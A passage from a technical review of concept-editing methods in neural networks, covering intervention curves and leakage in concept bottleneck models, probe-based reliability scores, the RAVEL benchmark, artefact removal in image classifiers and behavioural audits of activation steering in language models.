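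Researchers can also compare a deliberate edit with random changes of the same length to the hidden state. Networks can tolerate many of these random changes because much of each change can fall in the null space, the set of directions that have no effect on a layer's output. In GPT-2 Small's MLP layers, the null space takes up at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so it contains on average at least three-quarters of a random change's squared length. It contained only about 42% of the squared length of the direction that Makelov and colleagues learned.

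Natural states can also differ greatly in how much change they tolerate. In Grant and colleagues' first hand-built network, no change shorter than 0.5 can switch on any unit for state B1, so the output stays the same. State B2 has no such margin because unit 1 is already at its threshold, and about half of all very small random changes would change its label to A.

An early experiment in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compared a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions with random states equally far from the original. The reconstructions changed the output more. But part of this gap may arise because random changes fall mostly in directions that have little effect on later layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the reconstructions were more unnatural.

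## Intervention experiments: correcting many concepts at once

A good edit that changes concepts to their true values should make the network give the right label more often. This is a common test of concept edits, and in several experiments accuracy stalled or fell as the number of corrections grew.

### Drawing an intervention curve

To draw an intervention curve, researchers take test images with known concepts and labels. They choose k concepts for each image, replace the network's values for those concepts with the true ones, rerun the later layers and measure how often the network predicts the correct label. Repeating this for larger values of k gives a curve of accuracy against the number of corrections. Researchers usually choose the concepts at random, often in groups of related ones, and average over several draws.

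Each correction supplies true information, so one expects the curve to rise. For an ideal predictor, which gives every label its exact probability given all the information it receives, this is a theorem. Its average logarithmic loss equals the entropy H of the label Y, a measure of remaining uncertainty. If X is the image and C_S the true values of the corrected concepts, then

$$H(Y\mid X, C_S)\;\le\;H(Y\mid X)$$

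Single images can get worse, like the earlier X-ray whose label was right by luck, but the average can't.

The theorem assumes that a correction adds to the information the predictor already has, but in a bottleneck model a correction replaces a number and discards any other information it contained. Once the user has corrected every concept, the label predictor's input depends only on the true concept values, so its accuracy can't exceed the best achievable from those values alone. If the model started above this limit, its accuracy must eventually fall as concepts are corrected, even if every corrected state looks natural.

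In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) created such a case with MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects. The label was the object's shape. The concepts included its colour and size but not its horizontal position, which is needed to work out the shape. An ordinary bottleneck model got 99.9% of the labels right, while two designs whose label predictors receive only yes-or-no concept values got 24.2%. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, so 24.2% is roughly what the ordinary model could achieve after a full set of corrections. The rest of its accuracy came from leakage, information in a concept's unit beyond that concept's value.

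Almudévar and colleagues report that corrections made only minor changes on MPI3D. This can't be true of the ordinary model when every unit is overwritten, because it should then lose about 75 percentage points.

### When corrected bottleneck units give worse labels

Almudévar and colleagues also plotted curves for three familiar image sets, again withholding some of the attributes. Their models used 64 of the 143 concepts for CIFAR-10, 12 of the 27 groups of bird attributes, and 20 of the 85 animal attributes in AwA2. Ordinary bottleneck models could make more errors after several corrections, which the researchers blame on leakage.

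The researchers measured leakage by training two classifiers to predict a withheld attribute, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the concepts and the model's units together. Leakage is the share of the attribute's uncertainty that the units remove beyond what the concepts explain. For ordinary bottleneck models, it was 18.5% on CIFAR-10, 3.8% on the bird dataset and 1.4% on AwA2. The different designs had nearly identical curves on AwA2, where leakage was lowest. This fits the leakage explanation, but the evidence is weak because there are only three datasets and they differ in many other ways.

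Laguna and colleagues tested post hoc bottleneck models, which offer a closer comparison. To build one, they kept the early layers of a trained network, trained a probe to predict concepts from the hidden state, and trained a new label predictor on the probe's outputs. They used two versions of a synthetic dataset with 50,000 examples. Corrections worked well in the version where the 30 labelled concepts fully determined the label, but hurt performance in the version where the label depended on 120 concepts, of which the model had only 30.

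In both versions, a correction replaced a predicted probability with 0 or 1, so extreme values alone can't explain why corrections helped in one and hurt in the other. Missing concepts are a better explanation. The label predictor may have relied on traces of the other 90 concepts in the probe's outputs, and the corrections would have erased those traces. Laguna and colleagues also suggest such leakage as a possible cause. They added a direct linear path from the hidden state to the label, which could supply some of the missing information. This slightly improved average performance but didn't make the curves steeper.

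Corrections to post hoc models also had little effect on chest X-rays, and were sometimes harmful. Laguna and colleagues compare this with the incomplete synthetic data, but missing concepts are a less convincing explanation here because the task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any finding, so a single confirmed finding such as edema should settle the label. The probe may be a more likely cause. It ranked images by concept only moderately well on MIMIC-CXR, with an average AUROC of 0.707. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A weak probe for a rare finding seldom gives a probability near 1, so setting it to 1 may give the label predictor a value it rarely saw in training.

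### Problems with the 5th and 95th percentiles

When a bottleneck model passes raw scores to the label predictor, a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite score. Researchers therefore usually follow Koh and colleagues in setting a concept's score to the 95th percentile for "true" and the 5th for "false". Almudévar and colleagues object that nothing in the model determines which score a true concept should have, because the score can also depend on other things in the image.

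Suppose a "has wings" unit is 3 for birds, 1 for bats and −3 for other animals, and the label predictor uses the difference between 3 and 1 to tell birds from bats. If a user confirms that a bat has wings, the software raises the unit from 1 to the 95th percentile, which is 3, and the label changes to "bird". The concept was already right before the correction and 3 is a natural score, so the damage comes entirely from leakage.

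Almudévar and colleagues also argue that the percentile rule ignores how scores are distributed. By Bayes' rule, a unit's score z given the concept's value c should follow

$$p(z\mid c)=\frac{p(c\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(c)}$$

For example, scores might form two equally common clusters, one around 2 for images with the concept and one around −2 for images without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a true concept, Bayes' rule gives the cluster around 2. The percentile rule gives 2.64, which only one in ten images with the concept exceeds.

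One such score is unremarkable, but many corrections make all the scores unusually high or low at once. If scores vary independently within their clusters, each concept's squared distance from its cluster centre, in standard deviations, averages 1 in natural states and is 1.64 after correction. After 10 corrections the total is 16.4, within the normal range around 10. After 112 corrections, the number of concepts in the usual bird data, the total is 184, almost five standard deviations above the natural average of 112.

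Such a state may be harmless. Every score is more extreme than usual but on the correct side, so a label predictor that adds up weighted evidence may give the same answer with more confidence. Rare concepts are a bigger problem. If a concept is true in 3% of images and the unit separates them perfectly, the 95th percentile falls among the images without the concept, so correcting it to "true" sets the unit to a score that means "false".

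They also object that these models split concepts with several possible values, such as wing colour, into separate yes-or-no concepts. In a toy dataset with four classes of unequal size, the separate units often gave more than one class a probability near 1. A user who corrects "wing is red" to true can therefore leave "wing is black" true as well. Correcting related attributes together, as Koh and colleagues did, avoids this.

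### Order of correction and noisy labels

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Shin and colleagues compared rules for choosing which concepts to correct. Later researchers adopted one that starts with the concepts the model is least certain about. The order can change how quickly a curve rises or cause a temporary dip, but it can't change where the curve ends, because the state with every concept corrected is the same in any order. Almudévar and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they corrected the least certain concepts first or used a random order, so the order is unlikely to explain their results.

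A more serious possibility is that some concept labels are wrong, in which case corrections based on them give the model false information. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tested this by replacing some of the bird concepts with random ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over the intervention curve for an ordinary bottleneck model and for one version of their design, which penalises surplus information in the units.

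| Random concepts | Ordinary model | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| 8 | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| 16 | 50.7% | 59.4% |
| 32 | 46.1% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 29.3% |

Noise lowered both curves, but 8 random concepts lowered the ordinary model's by only about 3 points. Its curve was also poor with no added noise. It averaged 54.4%, while the same type of model identified 70.8% of birds without any corrections, so accuracy was mostly lower after corrections than before.

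### Training that limits surplus information

If leakage causes the falls, removing it should make the curves steadier. Two groups tried to remove it with an information bottleneck, a training penalty on how much information a representation contains about the input.

Almudévar and colleagues call their version a minimal concept bottleneck model. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is a weight γ times the squared difference between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. A unit that always matched its target would contain only the concept's value. To correct a concept, the user sets the unit to the target instead of a percentile.

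With low and medium weights, these models had the best intervention curves, especially before users had corrected every concept. A high weight made the curves steeper when users corrected most of the concepts, but it also lowered accuracy before any correction. On birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% in the ordinary model to 73.5%, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. The lower starting point may explain part of the steeper rise.

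These results don't isolate leakage as the cause, because the minimal models also differ from ordinary ones in other ways. During training, the penalty pulls the encoder's outputs towards 3 and −3, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 spreads the units around those outputs. A correction then puts each unit near the centre of the values the label predictor was trained on, so it avoids unnatural extremes as well as leakage. On CIFAR-10 the measured leakage barely changed, from 18.5% to between 17.6% and 18.1%. If the curves improved there too, as Almudévar and colleagues' general description implies, something other than a drop in measured leakage probably contributed.

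The same problem affects the comparison with models that pass only yes-or-no values to the label predictor, a group in which Almudévar and colleagues include stochastic concept bottleneck models. Corrections worked more reliably in these models too. Their units leaked about as much on CIFAR-10 (18.2 to 18.3%), but the leaked information couldn't reach the label predictor. That predictor also always receives values of 0 or 1, so a corrected value is a normal input for it. A cleaner test would use an ordinary model and change only the value written in, for example from the percentile to the unit's average over training images with that concept value. If accuracy still fell, extreme values couldn't be the main cause.

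Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise all the information that the concept units carry about the image. They tested two versions of the penalty, correcting randomly chosen groups of concepts and averaging over five repetitions. In ordinary models that passed graded scores to a jointly trained label predictor, accuracy dipped markedly partway through the corrections. They report that models with the penalty improved with every group corrected. On AwA2, accuracy averaged over the correction curve was 84.8% for the ordinary model and 91.5% and 92.2% with the two penalties. On birds, a score for impurity in individual concept units fell from 4.69 to about 2.

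A mixture of corrected and uncorrected units might explain why accuracy dips and then recovers as more concepts are corrected. Halfway along the curve, the label predictor receives some units that still contain leaked information and others that have lost it through correction, a combination that never occurred in training. If this mixture causes the dip, leakage and unnatural states would be parts of the same explanation. The limit on how accurately concepts alone can predict the label can't explain the dip, because accuracy later recovers.

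Three of Galliamov and colleagues' own results complicate their conclusion that less leakage made the curves steadier:

- Ordinary bottleneck models sometimes carried *less* information about the image than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary training discards useful information along with the useless.
- Six different strengths of the penalty gave inconclusive results, so they found no clear relation between the strength of the remedy and its benefit.
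- On birds, one penalised model had an accuracy of 72.7% before corrections but an average of 65.6% over the curve. A curve that rose steadily from 72.7% couldn't have that average, so either the curve came from a less accurate model or it wasn't steady.

Leakage can cause further trouble on inputs unlike the training data, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, use a different penalty, which encourages the network's image filters to form separate groups with similar activity. As a check, they wrote in wrong concept values as well as true ones. A flat curve for true corrections could mean that the label predictor ignores the concepts, in which case wrong values should also have little effect. In their model, true values improved its predictions and wrong values made them worse. But the gain from true values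 only approached that of an ordinary bottleneck model. Each result comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues claim only an association, not a causal effect.

### Corrections to hidden layers

In their main experiments, Laguna and colleagues applied their editing method, with a linear probe, to networks without concept units. They corrected random subsets of concepts, repeated each experiment ten times and plotted AUROC against the number of corrections. The limit on fully corrected bottleneck units doesn't apply to these networks, because the edited state starts from the original one and can retain other information about the image.

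| Data | Labelled concepts | Effect on the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete | 30 | Improved |
| Synthetic, incomplete | 30 of 120 | Improved |
| AwA2 | 85 | Improved |
| Birds | 112 | Improved |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | Improved |
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | No useful improvement |
| CheXpert | 13 | No useful improvement |

CheXpert is a second collection of chest X-rays, from Stanford Hospital, with 49,408 images after filtering. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray networks may not rely strongly on the listed findings. The table shows that an incomplete concept list doesn't by itself prevent improvement, since corrections to the hidden layer helped on the same synthetic data where corrections hurt the post hoc bottleneck model.

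A weak probe doesn't fully explain the X-ray failures either. The average AUROC for reading concepts from the original network was higher on MIMIC-CXR (0.743) than on the complete synthetic data (0.716) and CIFAR-10 (0.713), where corrections helped. But AUROC doesn't reflect how rare a concept is, and the probe's precision was far lower on the X-ray findings than on the other two datasets.

Correcting uncertain concepts first produced faster improvement on AwA2. The order made no difference on the synthetic data, whose concepts are about equally hard to predict and equally useful. A nonlinear probe improved the results on both datasets. A higher λ did too, so greater distance from the original state didn't reduce accuracy in these tests.

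The choice of distance measure had a clearer effect. When Laguna and colleagues replaced Euclidean with cosine distance, corrections became less effective on the synthetic data and AwA2. On AwA2, the corrections slightly lowered the original network's AUROC, which was already 0.996 without them and so had almost no room to improve. Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's hidden states.

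Cosine distance probably causes difficulty because it restrains the edit much less than Euclidean distance does. If a state has length 10, moving it by 1 at right angles adds 1 to the Euclidean penalty but only about 0.005 to the cosine penalty, and lengthening it adds nothing to the cosine penalty. With the same λ, the search can therefore move much further from the original state. This is consistent with damage from unnatural states, but Laguna and colleagues didn't report how far the edited states were from natural ones.

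Their fix for the X-ray networks is better evidence of where the problem lies. They fine-tuned the later layers to predict the right label from edited states, correcting a random half of the concepts each time. Afterwards, corrections on both X-ray datasets worked better than in an ordinary bottleneck model. Even without corrections, AUROC on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.789 to 0.808.

Fine-tuning left the early layers and the probe unchanged, and the search for an edited state doesn't involve the later layers. The same corrections therefore produced the same edited states before and after fine-tuning. Those states must have contained useful information that the original later layers did not use. Wrong concept labels are an unlikely explanation for the failure, because the tuned network benefited from the same labels.

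It doesn't settle whether the edited states were too unnatural or the edits too weak. The later layers may have learned to process an unfamiliar kind of state, or to respond more strongly to small changes in a familiar one. In the earlier one-concept calculation, the default λ closes less than half the gap between the probe's reading and the desired value, so the edits may well have been too weak. Raising λ on the original X-ray networks would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy should improve if the edits were too weak, and stay flat or fall if the states were already too unnatural.

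## Probe-based tests: damage to concepts that were not edited

An intervention curve can rise even if correcting a model's edema concept for a chest X-ray also makes the model represent a pleural effusion that isn't there. To detect this kind of damage, researchers label several concepts, edit one, and compare the probe readings of the others before and after the edit.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

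Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, express this comparison as three scores. For each concept, they train a validation probe that outputs a probability for each of the concept's possible values. They compare two of these outputs using total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, TV is the size of the change in the probability of "yes".

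Completeness measures how close the target concept's reading comes to the intended one:

$$C = 1-\mathrm{TV}(\text{reading after edit},\ \text{intended reading})$$

If the edit sets a value, that value has probability 1 in the intended reading. If the edit erases a concept, all k values have equal probability in the intended reading, and the distance is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

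Selectivity measures how little a non-target concept's reading changes:

$$S = 1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\text{reading after edit},\ \text{reading before})}{m}$$

Here m is the largest possible change from the original reading, equal to 1 minus the smallest probability in that reading. With several non-target concepts, S is the average of their scores. Reliability is the harmonic mean of C and S, R = 2CS/(C + S).

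Suppose a doctor sets edema to "present". The edema reading rises to 0.9, but the effusion reading also rises, from 0.2 to 0.6. Completeness is 0.9. The effusion reading could have changed by at most 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. If the doctor had left the state unchanged, with an edema reading of 0.1, completeness would be 0.1 and selectivity 1. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.55, but their harmonic mean is about 0.18.

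These scores count any change in an unedited concept as damage, so a rise in effusion lowers selectivity even when the edit should cause that rise. Canby and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two concepts that should not affect each other.

### Editing the number of a noun in BERT

They tested BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia sentences with the verb removed. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the correct verb is "locks", not "lock". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The non-target concept was the number of the other noun before the verb ("keys"), which shouldn't change when "boy" becomes "boys".

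Forty per cent of the sentences went to training the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to training the validation probes, and the remaining 20% to testing. This separation matters because an edit designed to change one probe's output will usually succeed on that probe, even if it only exploits the probe's mistakes.

The validation probes also need data in which the two concepts are independent. In the test sentences, the second noun was plural about 14% of the time after a singular subject and 29% after a plural one. A probe trained on such sentences could use the subject's number as a clue to the second noun's. Even a perfect edit of the subject's number could then change the probe's reading of the second noun, which would look like collateral damage. Canby and colleagues therefore dropped sentences from the validation data until the correlation was gone. They kept the correlation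 in the data for the editing probes because people who edit networks in practice often can't remove it.

The comparison covered six methods. INLP and RLACE erase the concept. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and removes the direction it uses, while RLACE searches for the directions whose removal most hampers a classifier. AlterRep sets a new value for the concept by pushing the state to the other side of the boundaries of INLP's classifiers. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which come from research on fooling image classifiers, change the state until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value, within a limit on how far each number may move. The table shows scores in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

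| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had warned that more powerful edits might cause more collateral damage. Results from the last layers fit that warning, but those from earlier layers show that simpler edits aren't always safer.

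INLP and AlterRep share their classifiers, so the difference in completeness must come from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues point out that sentences with "boys" exist, but English has no nouns without grammatical number. A hidden state with number erased therefore corresponds to no sentence, and they suspect that the problem lies more in the idea of erasing a concept than in either method.

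Two features of the test may also have lowered the erasing scores. First, the validation probes in the table are nonlinear, whereas INLP and RLACE remove only what a linear classifier can use. With linear validation probes, both methods scored higher for completeness and lower for selectivity. Second, 70% of the subjects were singular. If a probe fell back on that rate when a state contained no information, it would output 0.7 instead of 0.5, and a perfect erasure would score only 0.6. Canby and colleagues see no reason to expect this from a probe never trained on erased states, but there is no strong reason to expect exactly 0.5 either.

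Before the edits, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep reduced this accuracy almost to zero, as expected if the edit had flipped the subject's number. The nonlinear methods could do the same, but only at strengths where selectivity was much lower. An edit can therefore have its full intended effect on the output while considerably changing the probe readings for other concepts.

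Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used the same scores on two newer models. Their own method, HDMI, needs no editing probe. It moves the state in the direction that most increases the model's preference for the new verb over the old one. On the Wikipedia sentences, it was about as complete as AlterRep and more selective:

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
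|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

AlterRep's selectivity ranges from 0.32 to 0.72 across the three models, so a good score on one model is weak evidence about another.

Some of their other scores are suspiciously good. For one set of sentences with reflexive pronouns, all four methods they compared had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models. The non-target concept was the type of the most recent preposition. If that type is the same in every sentence, or if none of the sentences has a preposition, a probe can learn to give the same answer for any state, and the measured selectivity will then be perfect whatever the edit does.

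### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that checks the model's answers instead of a probe's readings. It covers attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A typical test runs the model on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, then replaces the part of Paris's hidden state that supposedly encodes the country with the same part of Tokyo's.

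The cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value (for example, Paris is now said to be in Japan). The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same (for example, people in Paris are still said to speak French). The overall "disentangle" score is the mean of the two.

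This average is generous to weak edits. Huang and colleagues mostly use questions that the model answers correctly, so leaving the state alone would give an isolation score near 100%, a cause score near 0, and an overall score of about 50%. Their results for Llama2-7B should be read against that figure:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
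| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS learns which directions to copy by training on the answers that the edit should produce. The multi-task version also trains on questions about other attributes, whose answers should stay the same. This helped. Language and continent were separable, but country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had the same difficulty, which suggests that it comes from how the model stores these attributes.

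The isolation score can also penalise a sensible change. A city's country determines its continent, but the benchmark gives full marks only to an edit that moves Paris to Japan and keeps it in Europe, a combination that no real city has. In this case, an edit cannot be both realistic and fully selective by the test's standard.

Huang and colleagues copy values from real inputs because most conceivable edits would set the hidden state to values that no input produces. Copying ensures that each part of the state has values from a real input, but the combination can still be unnatural, as the geometric proofs showed.

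Later methods have scored higher. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose which words' hidden states to edit and along which directions. Their method scored 84.7% overall on Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. Averaged over the five kinds of entity, the cause score rose from 64% to 72% and the isolation score from 87% to 97%. Because the overall score is an ordinary average, a less successful variant scored 54.8% even though it changed the target attribute only 12% of the time. The harmonic mean of its average cause and isolation scores is 21%.

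A method this flexible might score higher without identifying how the model stores anything. If the second network were given the attribute each question was about, it could edit only when that attribute was the target, and isolation would be perfect. Sun and colleagues therefore withheld this information. They also required the network to match each edited word with a single word in the other prompt. Without that rule, one version blended many hidden states and scored almost perfectly, but it failed completely when they applied the rule.

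Other work has extended the benchmark to more methods and models. *MIB* (2025) includes the country, continent and language of cities, and reports that these are partly separable, though less so in Llama-3. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the test to sparse autoencoders by learning which of their features to copy from one city to another. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a cause score of 0.6 for its autoencoder, about double that of others with similarly few active features. The higher score is progress in changing the target, but the cause score does not measure collateral change.

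Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, tried to avoid using the prepared answers that DAS needs. The user lists the possible answers, and the method takes its training targets from the probabilities the unedited model gives those answers. On RAVEL, the method did worse than DAS for every model and attribute tested, but better than nearly all the other published methods. Muratore and Mathis attribute the gap with DAS to the model spreading its probability over many answers.

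### Removing a learned artefact from image models

With images, researchers can add a concept to the picture itself and see how the hidden state changes. Pahde and colleagues did this to test the two kinds of concept direction described earlier, the filter (a linear classifier's weights) and the pattern (the difference between average states with and without the concept). They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin photograph collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated images of artificial birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, they took the difference between the hidden states with and without the concept as the true direction.

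The pattern was closer than the filter to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and on all three datasets. The filter was better at detecting whether the concept was present. Rescaling the hidden state's values before training brought the filter closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

The test suits the pattern because, if a concept is unrelated to everything else in the images, the average of the true directions equals the difference of averages that the pattern estimates. When concepts are correlated, the two are no longer equal, because images with the concept also differ from the rest in other ways.

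Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to make networks ignore an artefact. Their method retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes when the hidden state moves along the concept direction. This alters the weights instead of the state, but a wrong direction can still damage other concepts. They measured accuracy on clean images and on copies that all contained the artefact. These are the results for ResNet-18, another image classifier, with the filter taken from a support vector machine:

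| Artefact | Test images | Uncorrected | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (skin) | Clean | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| | With artefact | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| Brightness (hand X-rays) | Clean | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| | With artefact | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| Band-aid (skin) | Clean | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| | With artefact | 79% | 79% | 79% |

For the timestamp, the pattern removed much more of the artefact's influence than the filter but lowered accuracy on clean images by eight percentage points, possibly because all the timestamps were on melanomas. If the comparison images included harmless moles, the difference of averages would contain features of melanoma as well as of the timestamp, and the network would have learned to ignore both. The pattern isn't always more damaging, though. On VGG-16, correcting for brightness with the filter lowered clean accuracy from 78 to 69%, while the pattern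 left it at 78%. A fairer comparison of the damage would adjust the penalties until both directions removed the artefact equally well.

Such a correction harms clean images because it is applied to every input, including those without the artefact. Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, studied this problem for a method that removes the artefact's direction from the hidden state. They applied the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class or when the artefact appears to be present. On the artificial birds and the skin photographs, this reduced the harm while keeping the network's reliance on the artefact low.

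Suppose 50 of 1,000 skin photographs show a band-aid, and a detector flags 45 of them along with 19 photographs that have no band-aid. Applying the correction only to flagged photographs alters 64 hidden states instead of 1,000, but misses five band-aids. The 19 wrongly flagged photographs are probably the ones whose hidden states most resemble those of band-aid images, so the correction may change them more than it would change a typical photograph without a band-aid.

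Making an edit conditional doesn't help when an image contains the artefact and the direction also affects a concept that should stay. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often occur together, so the usual method finds similar directions for them. If the two directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving a state by 2 along "beard" also moves it by 1.2 along "necktie". Erogullari and colleagues adjust the directions with a penalty that pushes them towards right angles, while trying to keep each one accurate for its own concept. They report that editing along the new directions affected correlated concepts less, both when adding a concept to generated images and when suppressing an artefact.

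When the directions are at right angles, the second number is zero by construction, so checking the generated images is much more informative than checking the directions. Making the directions perpendicular also doesn't remove the correlation in the data. The earlier lower bound on the length of a selective edit still applies, so adding a beard without a necktie is easy only to the extent that natural images include bearded men without ties.

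### When a probe misreads an edited state

The main weakness of these scores is that researchers train the validation probes on natural states, and a probe that is accurate on those states may be inaccurate on off-distribution ones.

Suppose an X-ray network stores effusion in two coordinates that are always equal in natural states, and the later layers use only the second. Three probes that read the first coordinate, the second, and their average would be equally accurate on natural states. If an edit to edema accidentally raised the first coordinate by 2, their effusion readings would rise by 2, 0 and 1 respectively. The second probe would be correct about the effect on the later layers, but the natural data give no reason to prefer it. If the edit had raised the second coordinate instead, the first probe would have missed real damage.

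The probes could disagree only when the two coordinates separated. A highly selective edit causes the same kind of separation when it changes one concept and leaves a correlated one unchanged. The selectivity score is therefore least trustworthy for edits that break strong correlations, and those edits most need checking.

A probe can also miss a change when the probability it outputs is already near 0 or 1. If an edit raises the log-odds of effusion from 5 to 9, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.9999 and selectivity is 0.99. Later layers may still respond strongly to the larger value.

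Canby and colleagues call the problem "validation probe distribution shift" and raise it mainly to explain the poor scores for erasing. They consider it safer to set a concept to a particular value, because a real sentence with that value exists, but the edit may not produce that sentence's hidden state. The three nonlinear methods in their test were designed to fool classifiers, and their low selectivity could reflect real damage, probe errors on the edited states, or both. The methods ranked the same with linear and nonlinear validation probes, which is reassuring, although probes trained on the same states can share the same errors.

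Removing the correlation between concepts from the validation data solves part of the problem, because the probe has to learn from unusual combinations as well as common ones. In the X-ray case, including more patients who have edema without effusion would help. But no selection of natural states can separate the two coordinates that are always equal.

Researchers can also keep edits within a range where probes are more likely to work. When Muratore and Mathis steer a model without copying from another prompt, they cap the length of the edit at a high percentile of the lengths of changes produced by swaps between real prompts. This rules out extremely large edits, but a short edit can still point in an unnatural direction, and the swaps used to set the limit can themselves produce unnatural states.

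Instead of using probes, RAVEL lets the later layers process the edited state and checks the model's answers. This directly measures the effect that matters, which is what those layers do with the state, so there is no probe to misread an unnatural state. However, the test detects only damage that changes an answer to one of its questions. It would miss a dormant change, like those in Grant and colleagues' small networks, unless a question supplied the context in which that change affects the output.

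When researchers can change the input, they could also check whether a validation probe is trustworthy for a given edit. For "the boy with the keys", they would run BERT on "the boys with the keys" and compare the resulting hidden state with the edited one. If the two are close in the directions that affect later layers, the edited state resembles those the probe was trained on. If they are far apart, a high selectivity score needs supporting evidence from the model's behaviour. Pahde and colleagues' paired images would allow the same check for artefacts, but checking edema would require two X-rays that differ only in edema.

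## Behavioural audits: side effects of concept edits in language models

In a behavioural audit, researchers steer a language model, let it write, and score the text for the target behaviour and for many others.

### Early audits

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features learned by a sparse autoencoder, at strengths from −20 to 20. It measured accuracy on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. For every feature, accuracy held up between about −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, sometimes so far that the model became unusable.

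Editing one concept affected others even inside the safe range. Raising a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. A test of general ability would not have detected this shift, some of which may be intended propagation if the two views tend to go together in the model's training text.

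The following year, Wu, Arora and colleagues released AxBench, which covers 500 concepts and compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on this benchmark. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that the only side effects AxBench covered were those on relevance and fluency.

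### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, such as showing initiative, using analogies, keeping answers minimal and disclosing uncertainty, and tested three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each behaviour, they computed the usual mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and scaled it to length 1 to give a direction v. They set the steering strength relative to the average length of a hidden state at the steered layer, so a strength of 0.02 adds a vector 2% as long as the average state.

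The researchers kept a direction only if steering with it moved the score for its target behaviour as intended. This left 52, 52 and 47 behaviours to steer in the three models, but all 67 still counted as possible side effects.

The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Filling in a row takes four steps:

1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text doesn't degenerate. Its perplexity under the unsteered model may rise by at most 20%, and it must not become too repetitive.
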